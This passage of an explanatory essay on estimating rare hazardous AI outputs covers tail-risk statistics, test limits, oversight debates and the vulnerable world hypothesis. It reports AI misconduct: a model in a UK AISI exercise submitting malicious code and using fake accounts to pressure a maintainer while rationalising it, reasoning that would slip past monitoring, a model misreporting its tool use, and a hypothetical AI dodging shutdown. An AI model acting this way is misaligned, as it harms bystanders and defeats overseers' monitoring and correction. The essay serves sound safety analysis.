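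Experiments on language models show that a small change in a request's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a separate model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to get around any safeguards. One question asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully was about 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording.

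They also put each of 313 harmful questions to several models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Every question asked for something harmful, so these figures don't measure the hazard rate for innocent requests. But they show that requests that look the same to a user can carry very different risks, and that one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

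### From a hazard rate to a yearly risk

If *N* uses are independent and each has a hazard rate *h*, the chance that at least one answer contains the hazard is:

**1 − (1 − h)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nh)**

The product *Nh* is the expected number of hazardous answers. If a tool receives a million open-ended design requests a year and the hazard rate is one in a million, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one hazardous answer in a year is 63%. The chance is below 100% because some years would have two or three hazardous answers and others none. With a hazard rate of one in a hundred million, the yearly chance is 1%. Over 50 years, at least one hazardous answer is virtually certain at the higher rate and has a chance of about 39% at the lower one.

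Wentworth's claim that mistakes will happen "regularly" therefore holds only for the first tool, even though users make requests equally often with both. An event here means a hazardous answer, whether or not it leads to damage. People who look for dangerous answers on purpose require a separate estimate, because they don't encounter them by chance.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. This holds if the probability stays the same, but Wentworth's critic doubted that it does.

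### Whether the rate keeps falling

The critic thought that accident rates could keep falling towards zero as people understand accidents better and take more care. Programmers already use tools to find their own mistakes, and AI could help in the same way. The critic hoped that rolls of the die would become rarer at a roughly exponential rate, so that the total would stay limited.

A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose the expected number of events is 0.1 in the first year and falls by 20% a year. The total over all future years is 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + … = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the chance of never having an event is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If the number stayed at 0.1 a year, the total over 50 years would be 5, and the chance of avoiding any event in that time would be under 1%.

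Aviation is a good test of the premise because its records go back so far. According to New Mobility News' *MIT* (2024), one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights between 1968 and 1977, one per 1.3 million between 1988 and 1997, and one per 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017. The risk fell about 23-fold in four decades. The Independent reported that Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the underlying study, said the risk keeps dropping by about 7% a year, even though people might expect it to level off.

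More recent figures fit a slightly slower fall of about 5% a year. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* quotes the head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, who put the rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

The critic was right that risk falls over time, at least for aviation, but how fast it falls also matters. The table applies different rates of decline to a tool that starts with 0.1 expected events a year.

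| Yearly fall in expected events | Expected events in 50 years | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 5% (fatal airline accidents, recently) | 1.8 | 16% |
| 7% (airline deaths, since 1968) | 1.4 | 25% |
| 20% (the invented example) | 0.5 | 61% |

At the pace of one of the most successful safety efforts in history, the tool would still probably have at least one event.

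The airline figures are also rates per boarding or per flight, while the model uses the total number of events, which also depends on how much the technology is used. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 2025, compared with a five-year average of 44. The rate was 1.32 per million flights, only slightly above its average of 1.27, so most of the difference came from extra flights. Use of a new technology can grow much faster than air travel. If the hazard rate of a tool fell by 20% a year while its use grew by 25%, the expected number of events would stay at 0.1 every year.

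A more serious difficulty is that airlines learn from accidents. They have dozens a year to investigate, and however terrible an accident is for those on board, the rest of the industry can apply what investigators find. In the story of the levers, too, pilots kept retracting the landing gear before anybody added the rubber wheel. If people learn about a hazard only from the disaster it causes, the rate doesn't fall before the first disaster. So for an event that allows no second try, the relevant row of the table is the one with no fall.

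People can learn without a disaster if smaller accidents or near misses have the same causes. If a tool often fails to mention that a design leaks radiation, its makers have a reason to check designs for other dangers too, perhaps including conversion into a bomb. The critic's argument is therefore strong for hazards that resemble common, survivable mistakes, but weak for hazards that have no milder version. We can't tell from the aviation record which kind of hazard a powerful tool would mostly have.

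### What a clean test record can prove

A developer could try to measure the hazard rate before release by having the tool answer a random sample of user requests and asking experts to check the answers for the hazard. If the experts find it in 12 of 10,000 answers, the estimated rate is 0.12%. If the hazard is rare, they will most likely find nothing.

The true rate of an event can be above zero even when *n* independent trials find none. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this limit when they read reports of operations without complications.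 *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact counts. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 10% after 29 trials without an event, below 1% after 299 and below 0.1% after 2,995.

Testers would therefore need about 3 million clean trials to show that the imaginary design tool has a hazard rate below one in a million. If an expert spent an hour checking each design, the work would take about 1,500 years full-time. Showing a rate below one in a hundred million would take a hundred times as long.

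The work also counts only if the experts recognise the hazard. If they notice it in only a tenth of the answers that contain it, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*, so 3,000 clean trials show only that the rate is below 1%. This problem is worst for hidden hazards, because an answer is recorded as clean when the experts overlook its danger.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strongly a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful outputs, favours the safer of two possible models. In one example, the riskier model produces harmful output twice as often as the safer one, and the test has 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. If the riskier model fails on 1% of prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely to come from the safer model, which is useful evidence. If the riskier model fails on 0.1%, a clean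 result is only about 1.3 times as likely to come from the safer model. If it fails on one prompt in a million, it would take about 1.4 million clean trials to double the odds in favour of the safer model, according to Kaur's formula.

A clean record can also lead people to overestimate the danger. *R-BED* warns that "a bound is not a measurement," and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) points out that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions. Suppose an old tool fails in 0.2% of uses and a new one has had no failures in 1,000 trials. The upper limit for the new tool is 0.3%, so a buyer who treated the limit as an estimate would keep the old tool, although the new one is probably safer. Putting 3/*n* in place of *h* in the formula for expected harm is the same mistake, and it makes an untested tool look dangerous mainly because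 it hasn't been tested.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to count

OpenAI has tried counting misbehaviour on a much larger scale than any panel of experts could. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. Another model then checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the new model was released, they ran the same checks on its real conversations to see how well the simulated replies had predicted its behaviour.

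OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The typical predicted rate of misbehaviour was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. Overall, the simulation showed no advantage over assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, although it usually did better where the rate changed substantially. OpenAI also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so a hazard rate of one in a million is too low for it to measure.

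Researchers have to extrapolate to estimate rarer behaviour. A model's answers to the same query vary, so even a query it nearly always refuses has some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if no failure occurs in the test.

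They then looked at how this probability grows as queries become more unusual. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, the top 1% might have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times rarer, the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, even though the test contains no query as bad as either.

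In mathematical terms, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S* is the share of queries that score above *s*, then:

**log S ≈ a × s + b**

The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of queries expected after release.

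Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

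They also predicted the chance that at least one query would produce a specific harmful answer, which is closer to what an estimate of yearly risk needs. With 1,000 queries, their predictions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is impressive for behaviour nobody had observed in the test, but it leaves a calculation of expected harm very uncertain. If the estimated hazard rate for the imaginary design tool were one in ten million, an error of that size in either direction would put the yearly chance of an event anywhere between 0.5% and 86%.

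These tests extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how a forecast can fail when the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of query. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts after release will contain about a hundred. If these prompts are unlike all the others, the highest scores in the test carry little information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast how likely a model's reply to real prompts with toxic content was to begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

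They proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated release, and adjusted the model so that the test would forecast the release more accurately. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. The method might help with dangers that developers can score during training, such as leaking a password, but they can't train a model to be predictable about a danger nobody has thought of.

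Other researchers make rare failures more common in the test and then correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead approached a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be the last of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, and a tester needs relatively few samples to measure a one-in-ten chance. They applied this method to excessively long or repetitive answers and found that the estimates varied a lot with the set of prompts used. They therefore describe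 the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates that users would experience.

Each of these methods needs a score or a judge that recognises the bad outcome, such as an offensive word, a harmful instruction or an overlong reply. None of the studies measured how often a correct, useful design contains a danger that its user doesn't see, so the hazard rate in Wentworth's story remains a guess. The methods could help if someone wrote a reliable check for a particular danger, such as whether a reactor design could be turned into a bomb, but that person would already have thought of the question that Wentworth's user forgot to ask.

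### When many users receive the same flaw

The calculations of yearly risk and the 3/*n* limit both assume that uses are independent. Pilots in different aircraft make mistakes more or less separately, but everyone who uses the same model is exposed to whatever it learned in training. For example, the misbehaviour that OpenAI predicted so badly for GPT-5.4, using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was a single behaviour that appeared in many users' conversations.

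Shared flaws change the pattern of events even when the average hazard rate stays the same. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that puts a hazard in one answer in 10,000, and a 99% chance that it has no flaw. The average hazard rate is one in a million, so a million uses a year bring one expected event. But the chance of at least one event in the first year is about 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if events were independent. If the flaw exists, users should expect about 100 events that year. Both a long run without accidents and a sudden cluster of them are therefore more likely than the simple formula suggests.

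A shared flaw can be easier to find than independent hazards. If the model has the flaw, 30,000 random trials would have a 95% chance of revealing it, but only about a 3% chance of revealing an independent hazard that occurs once in a million requests. However, a million test requests that repeat the same thousand questions may be worth little more than a thousand trials, in which case the upper limit on the hazard rate would be closer to 0.3% than to three in a million.

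How much repetition adds to expected harm depends on the hazard. If a tool gives 10,000 households a heater design that leaks carbon monoxide, each copy endangers another family, so the harm grows with the number of answers. But the harm from giving that many people the fusion generator design hardly grows after one of them publishes it.

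## Whether the user, a reviewer or the tool would notice the danger

The obvious way to lower *u*, the chance that a hazard goes unnoticed, is to ask the tool whether its design is dangerous. In the fusion generator story, asking once would have been enough to reveal the danger.

### Three ways that asking can fail

Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) returned to the problem of supervising an AI by questioning it. In the comments he separated three ways in which this can fail:

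- Nobody asks. Wentworth blamed organisations for this, because he considers any group of more than ten people dysfunctional by default.
- The answer has little to do with what the system has worked out. Developers don't know how to train a system to turn a question into a query to its own model of the world and then put the result back into words.
- People don't know which questions matter. They can't solve this by asking the AI what to ask, because they would need to know what matters in order to check its reply.

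Wentworth was replying to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had proposed asking the AI very general questions, for example "will we be happy with the outcomes?" after it suggests an action. Supervisors can ask this without understanding fusion, and Shlegeris suggested repeating such questions every five minutes if necessary. He expected an AI to be able to answer them correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone as a side effect, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. He also disagreed that nobody would ask.

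Wentworth objected that this question does not cover effects that people would never notice but would be unhappy about if they did. The objection matters little for the fusion generator, since everybody would notice home-made warheads, but it matters more for a design that leaks a little radiation, if nobody ever traces the illnesses back to it. A better question could cover that case, but Wentworth expected people supervising something smarter than themselves to keep leaving gaps in their questions.

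To illustrate the second failure, he imagined someone typing Shlegeris's questions into GPT-3, which would simply predict what text usually follows such questions on the internet. A researcher inspects the model's inner workings and confirms that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The researcher's boss decides to trust the answer, although it has no connection with whether the plan is safe. Shlegeris agreed about GPT-3 but not about later systems. He thought a dangerous model that had learned to give answers human judges rated highly would have to be thinking about deception.

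That disagreement concerns an AI whose goals conflict with people's. A tool that has designed a generator may have nothing to hide, so a wrong answer from it is weaker evidence of deceit. But asking it general questions takes just as little effort.

How much it helps to ask the tool repeatedly depends on why it misses dangers. Suppose one question fails to reveal a danger 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, five questions will all fail only about 0.2% of the time. But if the tool can never recognise 20% of dangers and misses the others one time in eight, a single question still fails 30% of the time, and repetition can't bring the failure rate below 20%.

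### Why a good designer might be a bad judge

A commenter called William_S questioned whether the second failure fit the rest of the story. If people can't get an AI to tell them whether they would be happy with a design, it's unclear why they would get a working generator from it rather than something that merely looks like a plan for one. A generator that doesn't work is unlikely to be turned into a warhead. Wentworth therefore needs to explain why a tool could design a working generator but couldn't judge whether people would be happy with it.

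Ramana Kumar, another commenter, argued that developers can score practical success by running a simulation or a test and reading a sensor, but no sensor can measure whether people will be happy with the result. A system learns to get things done by training on scores that developers can measure, so it could become an excellent engineer without learning to judge whether people will welcome its work.

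Kumar's answer shows how the gap could arise without deceit, but it applies better to people's overall satisfaction than to particular dangers. A simulation can measure whether a generator leaks radiation, and perhaps how much energy it could release at once. Once somebody had thought to ask those questions, developers could reward correct answers much as they reward power output. For specific physical dangers, the harder problem is Wentworth's third one, knowing what to ask.

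In reply, William_S proposed a form of feedback that also addresses this problem. The AI writes a critique of a proposed action, and receives a reward of 1 if a human judge is unhappy with the expected outcome after reading it, and 0 otherwise. Developers can give this reward before the generator exists. The judge doesn't have to name the danger in advance, because the AI searches for it.

William_S acknowledged an obvious flaw in this reward. The AI earns it by persuading the judge, so it might talk the judge out of good designs as well as bad ones. Further rounds might correct this, for example a debate in which another AI answers the critique. William_S called the problem "hard but potentially tractable" and concluded that a disaster scenario now needed more steps. Either people would have to ignore a true warning because the AI can make any design look bad, or the danger would have to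 be too complicated for a critique to explain.

### What the tool knows and what it reports

In the same discussion, leogao divided disasters caused by AI into three cases: the AI intends the harm, foresees it as a side effect and does nothing about it, or doesn't foresee it. Leogao was writing about human extinction, but the division also works for a single dangerous answer. The first case would include a planning system that chooses misleading explanations for their effect on the reader. The fusion story is a mild example of the second.

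The second case becomes much harder if asking the model directly doesn't reveal what it has worked out. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. It is hard because developers train models to answer questions by rewarding answers that human judges believe are correct. One model might earn the reward by reporting its own predictions, and another by predicting what the judges will believe. Their answers differ only where the judges are wrong, for example about a design that looks harmless but can be turned into a bomb. In those cases, the model that repeats the judges' mistake gets the higher reward.

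Wentworth thought that ELK researchers were asking the right questions, and he expected people to use a reliable and reasonably efficient solution because it would be worth a lot of money. Leogao pointed out, however, that an AI with its own goals might learn that people shut it down whenever they discover what its plans would do. It would then benefit from making plans whose consequences even it could not foresee, or from preventing the shutdown. A tool without goals has no such incentive, but checking its answers has a milder version of the same effect, because if developers discard every design that the tool reports as dangerous, the dangers that remain are the ones it fails to detect.

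A solution to ELK would not help in the third case, where the model doesn't know about the danger. The model could have worked out some of these dangers with more care, but nobody could have foreseen the others. leogao thought that such unforeseeable failures would remain even if alignment were solved. Human experts overlook dangers too, as physicists did when they missed a reaction in a bomb test.

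It isn't clear how often a very capable tool would fall into this case. The commenter Donald Hobson expected a superhuman AI to keep track of every consequence that might be important, including human extinction. Wentworth answered "Lazy data structures", which compute a value only when something needs it. Hobson replied that an AI with a goal would need this value, because human extinction could affect the goal in various ways. That reply works less well for a tool, because a request for a cheap generator that can power a house doesn't require the tool to calculate what else the design could do.

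### Helping only a user who understands

One proposal would make the tool responsible for pointing out the danger. A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, probably the alignment researcher Abram Demski, called it "consent-based helpfulness." The system would help only if it were confident enough that the user wants the result and understands its implications in enough detail. In the fusion example, it would keep talking with the user until the user clearly understood and approved of the consequences for society.

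Asking for informed approval leaves the decision with the person. The commenter compared this with an agent that infers people's values and concludes that they wouldn't want garage fusion if it endangered the world. Such an agent might pursue a flawed approximation of those values, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the user.

The proposal addresses users who forget to ask. But the tool must still recognise the danger and choose which of a design's many consequences to discuss, the selection problem Yudkowsky illustrated with the burning house. The user also can't consent on behalf of everyone else the danger affects. Someone who wants to build a warhead in a garage already understands and approves of the implications, so the conversation protects against hidden hazards but doesn't prevent misuse. The longer the conversation takes, the more reason users have to prefer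 a tool that skips it.

### Whether models warn without being asked

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Wentworth's story, with security flaws in place of bombs. They took five widely used open-source projects, removed code at places with a known memory error, and asked AI coding agents to write the missing part. In half of the tasks, similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure, and the agents often copied its weakness.

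When a result was flawed, the researchers checked whether the agent's closing message warned the user about the flaw. For three of the agents, they also continued the conversation by asking the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. They counted the review as a success only if it identified the specific flaw.

| Agent | Warned without being asked | Found the flaw when asked to review |
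|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.9% | not tested |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | not tested |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of answers, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. The experiment tested agents, but the result is also relevant to tools, because the user receives work with an unmentioned flaw. It doesn't prove that the agents knew about the flaw while writing the code, since they may have first noticed it when asked for a review. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code in at least 75% of explanations, which resembles the imitating tool that copies a careless author.

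This result gives some support to Shlegeris's case for general questions, because the review question mentioned neither security nor memory and still revealed about 70% of the flaws. But "bugs" is a familiar category to programmers, and the models have presumably read many descriptions of memory errors. A general question is much less certain to work as well for a new kind of machine.

Sun and colleagues found that a general reminder about security in advance also helped. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in projects where the similar code was sound, but only 68% of the time where it was unsound.

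Missing warnings also occur in ordinary advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South. The failures it recorded included 50 cases without a referral to a professional and 9 in which potentially harmful advice came without a safety warning. In one, ChatGPT recommended paraquat, a highly toxic herbicide, to an untrained user without mentioning its toxicity or protective equipment. The danger of paraquat is well known, so this hazard was within human understanding.

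Tests may make such omissions look rarer than they are. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that answers to mental health questions had a higher risk of omission when the message was long, realistic or expressed great distress. Short test questions have none of these features.

Agents' mistakes give a rough idea of how leogao's second and third cases compare in frequency. *AURA-Eval* (2026) kept a request the same but increased the number of people it affected or removed human supervision. The agent showed no clear recognition of the risk in 77% of the resulting failures, and in 22% it named the risk but took the unsafe action anyway. The 77% may include some failures where the agent recognised the risk without writing it down.

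*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents often failed to spot a risk in a particular situation even when they understood that type of risk in general, and often failed to act safely even when they spotted it.

### AI reviews as critiques

The reviews in Sun and colleagues' experiment are also a partial test of William_S's proposal, because an AI criticised a piece of work before anyone used it. Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran a similar test on older models in *Broken by Default*. They asked five models to write security-sensitive code, proved mathematically that some of it was vulnerable, and gave each piece back to the model that had written it. The models identified 70 of the 89 vulnerable pieces (79%), and individual models ranged from 67% to 100%. This result is close to Sun and colleagues', but it is weaker evidence because Blain and Noiseux run a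 security start-up and used its software to find the vulnerabilities.

We can use these figures to estimate how much harm a developer could prevent by making the tool review every answer automatically. Suppose that unprompted warnings reveal 4% of hazards, a review reveals 70%, and users always heed what they read. If one user in ten asks for a review, *u* is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.89. If the software requests a review every time, *u* falls to 0.30, and expected harm from these hazards falls by two thirds. Wentworth uses similar reasoning on a larger scale to argue for having designers ask the questions once.

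The calculation leaves out false alarms. In both experiments, the researchers requested reviews only of code they already knew was flawed, so they didn't measure how often the models would have criticised sound code. That rate matters a great deal when hazards are rare. Suppose that one design in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a critic flags every dangerous design but also 1% of the safe ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one, and people will soon have good reason to ignore it. So a judge might disregard a true warning, as William_S worries, simply because the critic has an ordinary error rate, even if it isn't especially manipulative.

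Neither experiment tested whether human judges made better decisions after reading the reviews. The results show that a model can often find a flaw it has just produced, but not that a judge could tell a sound critique from a merely persuasive one, which William_S's method requires.

### People who check AI answers

If the tool says nothing, the user or another reviewer has to find the danger. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions in which developers programmed with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw immediately that the AI's code let any user edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns, and it described a type of attack the developer had not thought of.

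The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or said they were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities. With only 14 sessions, the share of people who catch vulnerabilities could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, one of the two successes came from asking the AI a general question, as Shlegeris would have predicted, and most participants never asked one, as Wentworth would have predicted.

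Using an AI may also make people overconfident. Blain and Noiseux describe a 2023 user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with AI assistants wrote significantly more vulnerabilities than people without them, yet were more confident in their code.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to explain why supervision often fails. They argue that to supervise a system, people need to know what it can do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when it nearly always works.

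If so, lowering the hazard rate *h* would raise *u*, which would cancel part of the gain. As an invented example, suppose a new model reduces the hazard rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but its users relax and overlook 90% of hazards instead of 30%. The rate of unnoticed hazards falls from 3 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, so the new model is safer by a factor of about three instead of ten. Fieldwork in a laboratory can't show how large the real effect is.

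Automatic checks are consistent, but they find only the problems their designers anticipated. Blain and Noiseux ran six standard code-checking tools on their earlier set of 90 proven vulnerabilities. The tools flagged only 2 of them, and only because the same code contained a different, well-known weakness. The models were much better than the tools at recognising these flaws, but only after somebody asked for a review.

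### When a model's answers and actions disagree

An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, shows what a direct question can and can't reveal. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

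Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this episode in a simulation and reported the work in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models on long tasks periodically replace their notes with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

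After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the prompt also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected a test.

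A reassuring interview is therefore poor evidence that an agent will behave safely. The result is less worrying for a tool, which can't go ahead despite its own answer. A person who asked the right question would have received a correct warning and could have stopped. But the wording of the question mattered. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

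The answers were also less reliable when the evidence was weaker. Mythos 5 often labeled the maintainer as simulated for bad reasons, such as the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers would also have. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also became more likely to label the maintainer as simulated as it got further into the task.

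Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they say their evidence for this is indirect. If a tool reasoned in the same way about a design it had spent hours on, it would lean towards judging the design safe. A model that had no part in the work might judge the design more fairly. The bias may not always be strong, since the coding agents reviewed their code in the same conversation in which they had written it and still found most of the flaws.

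Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for examining the design. In a separate incident at Anthropic, also involving Mythos 5, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A human reviewer who checks a tool's explanation but not its output could miss a danger for the same reason.

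## What it takes to turn a dangerous answer into mass harm

Even if a dangerous answer gets past the tool, the user and every reviewer, somebody still has to turn it into damage. The chance that this happens is *d*, the next factor in expected harm. In Wentworth's fusion generator story, *d* is close to 1, but real nuclear weapons are much harder to make. The size of *d* therefore depends partly on whether cheap, simple and hugely destructive technologies exist for a tool to find.

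### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

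Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If a government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have speculated about the reason. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal either. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, society survives under strict surveillance and without electricity or glass.

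He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

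- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable system exists for solving global problems that need cooperation between states.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

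A technology that is harder to use than a weapon made from glass and a battery can still be a black ball if each attempt does so much damage that few are needed. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky nuclear device of modest power, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape, although well-funded terrorists would become a much greater threat. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would last only a few years.

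The number of attempts depends on how many people are able to make one. Suppose one person in a million would make an attempt in a given year if able. We should then expect one attempt every thousand years if only 1,000 specialists have the ability, but 100 attempts a year if 100 million people have it. These figures are invented, and specialists may be more or less willing than other people. But by giving more people the ability, a tool could raise *d* enormously without changing anyone's motives.

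### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) calls technologies of this kind "recipes for ruin". They are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen gives several reasons not to conclude that none exists.

One is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Until then, the idea of such a fire would seem absurd, and nothing in the planet's history would hint at it.

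Nielsen argues that our survival so far doesn't rule out an easy catastrophe, because chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years. A person who understands the subject doesn't search at random, and neither does a powerful tool, whose value lies in finding arrangements that nature and human inventors have missed.

He also worked out what a nuclear explosion would cost if energy were the only expense. The energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 as electricity, while an American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including its development. The obstacle to getting nuclear weapons is therefore a material that is hard to make by every known method, rather than the cost of energy. An unknown method might be easier.

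Nielsen contrasts this with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which people are extremely unlikely ever to develop capabilities that make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even with today's institutions. He had implicitly believed this for most of his life. He thinks people who disagree about the risks of AI often disagree about which of these worlds they live in.

In a later essay, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) applied the idea to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Nielsen thinks the main problem is the power of the knowledge such a system would provide. In Nielsen's view, the many people who dismiss the dangers because they find it implausible that an AI would escape control and turn on humanity are overlooking this problem. Quantum mechanics helped people develop modern medicine, new materials and computers, but also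 nuclear weapons. Knowledge that serves both helpful and harmful ends is called dual use. A system that is very good at discovering helpful truths would also uncover closely related dangerous ones, even if it had no goals of its own.

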